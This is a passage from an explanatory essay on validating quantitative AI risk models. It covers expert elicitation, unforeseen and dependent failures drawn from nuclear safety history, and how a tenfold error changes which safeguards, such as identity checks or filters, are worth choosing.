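Analysts can still check parts of a model, for instance by comparing its predictions with a trial of one stage of an attack. Murray and colleagues also think security companies could test their ransomware model's prediction that each criminal group would carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal data once AI could solve every task in BountyBench.

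A change in the number of attacks would be harder to interpret than the results of a trial. AI models improve every few months, so it may be impossible to tell which level of ability caused the change. If the predicted increase didn't appear, the forecasters could blame the risk model's assumptions about access and defences. A fair test therefore has to state beforehand the level of access and the defences that the prediction assumes.

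Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a model's consistency by checking whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the estimates. A model that passes is less sensitive to the choice of expert, but all the experts could be wrong in the same way.

They also recommend building several models with different structures, as climate scientists do. Agreement between such models is more reassuring when they draw on different evidence than when they use the same benchmarks or experts. SaferAI calls comparing its models with real incident data an essential step, but has not yet done so.

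### Objections to the numbers

Risk models omit failures that nobody has thought of. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled several safety systems. The Reactor Safety Study, which came out later that year, gave fires little attention. Workshop participants worried that AI risk estimates also miss unforeseen failures, and suggested treating many current estimates as lower limits.

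The modellers reply that someone who judges a system "adequately safe" may have overlooked the same failures, and readers would have no way to tell. With a written list of scenarios, a critic can point out that fire is missing, and nuclear analysts did later add it to their models. This is a good reason to write the list down, but the total still leaves out any scenario that isn't on it.

Dependence between failures is also a common source of error. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out backup generators at several reactors. Murray and colleagues describe a similar danger for AI, in which tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities and every risk estimate that uses those tests is therefore too low. They expect this possibility to outweigh any other factor once analysts include it. A qualitative assessment based on the same tests would have the same fault, but in a quantitative risk model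 a reviewer can replace the assumption of independence and see how much the result changes.

People also respond to one another's actions. According to Murray and colleagues, criminals who used the LockBit ransomware service received about $30,000 per attack in 2024 but about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the service. An analyst who relied on the 2024 figure would have overestimated the 2025 figure about sixfold.

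One commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that experts could allow for such reactions better if analysts asked them for the total damage. The commenter adds that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, their agreement hides the real dispute, which is about how to combine the answers. SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that they may each imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It cites older research in favour of splitting questions up, but has not compared the two approaches itself. Until someone does, it is sensible to ask both ways, as Halstead and Righetti did for computer worms.

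Precise numbers can also inspire false confidence. Workshop participants warned that adding detail to a model can make this worse when the data are poor. Murray and colleagues answer that vague forecasts don't get corrected. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, the modelers have to explain why, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is compatible with almost any outcome.

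This reply is persuasive where people compare estimates with outcomes. Nuclear engineers spent decades criticising and revising their estimates, but the AI risk models have not yet been tested against real outcomes. Until they are, modellers should publish the range and the order of magnitude, and leave out digits that the evidence can't support.

### What survives a tenfold error

Suppose a risk model predicts that cyberattacks will cause $16 million of damage a year. Identity checks would halve the number of attackers, preventing $8 million of damage, and a filter would cut attackers' chance of success by 20%, preventing $3.2 million. If the damage per attack is really ten times lower, the checks would prevent $0.8 million and the filter $0.32 million, so the checks are still the better measure.

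The error may still change whether the identity checks are worth paying for. If they cost $2 million a year, they are worth the money on the first estimate but not on the second. An error that affects only one of the safeguards can also change the ranking. If most attackers can get past the identity checks with stolen documents, the filter may be better.

A risk model can also reveal gaps even if its estimate of the total risk is badly wrong. The finding about minor events at reactors, for example, did not depend on whether a core melts once in 20,000 years or once in 2,000.

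An estimate just below a fixed limit doesn't show that the limit is met if the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the limit is one serious harm a year and the estimate is 0.8, the true figure could be 8. An estimate of 0.05 would still be within the limit after a tenfold error. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates when comparing risks with thresholds, but accept rougher figures when deciding which safeguards to try first.
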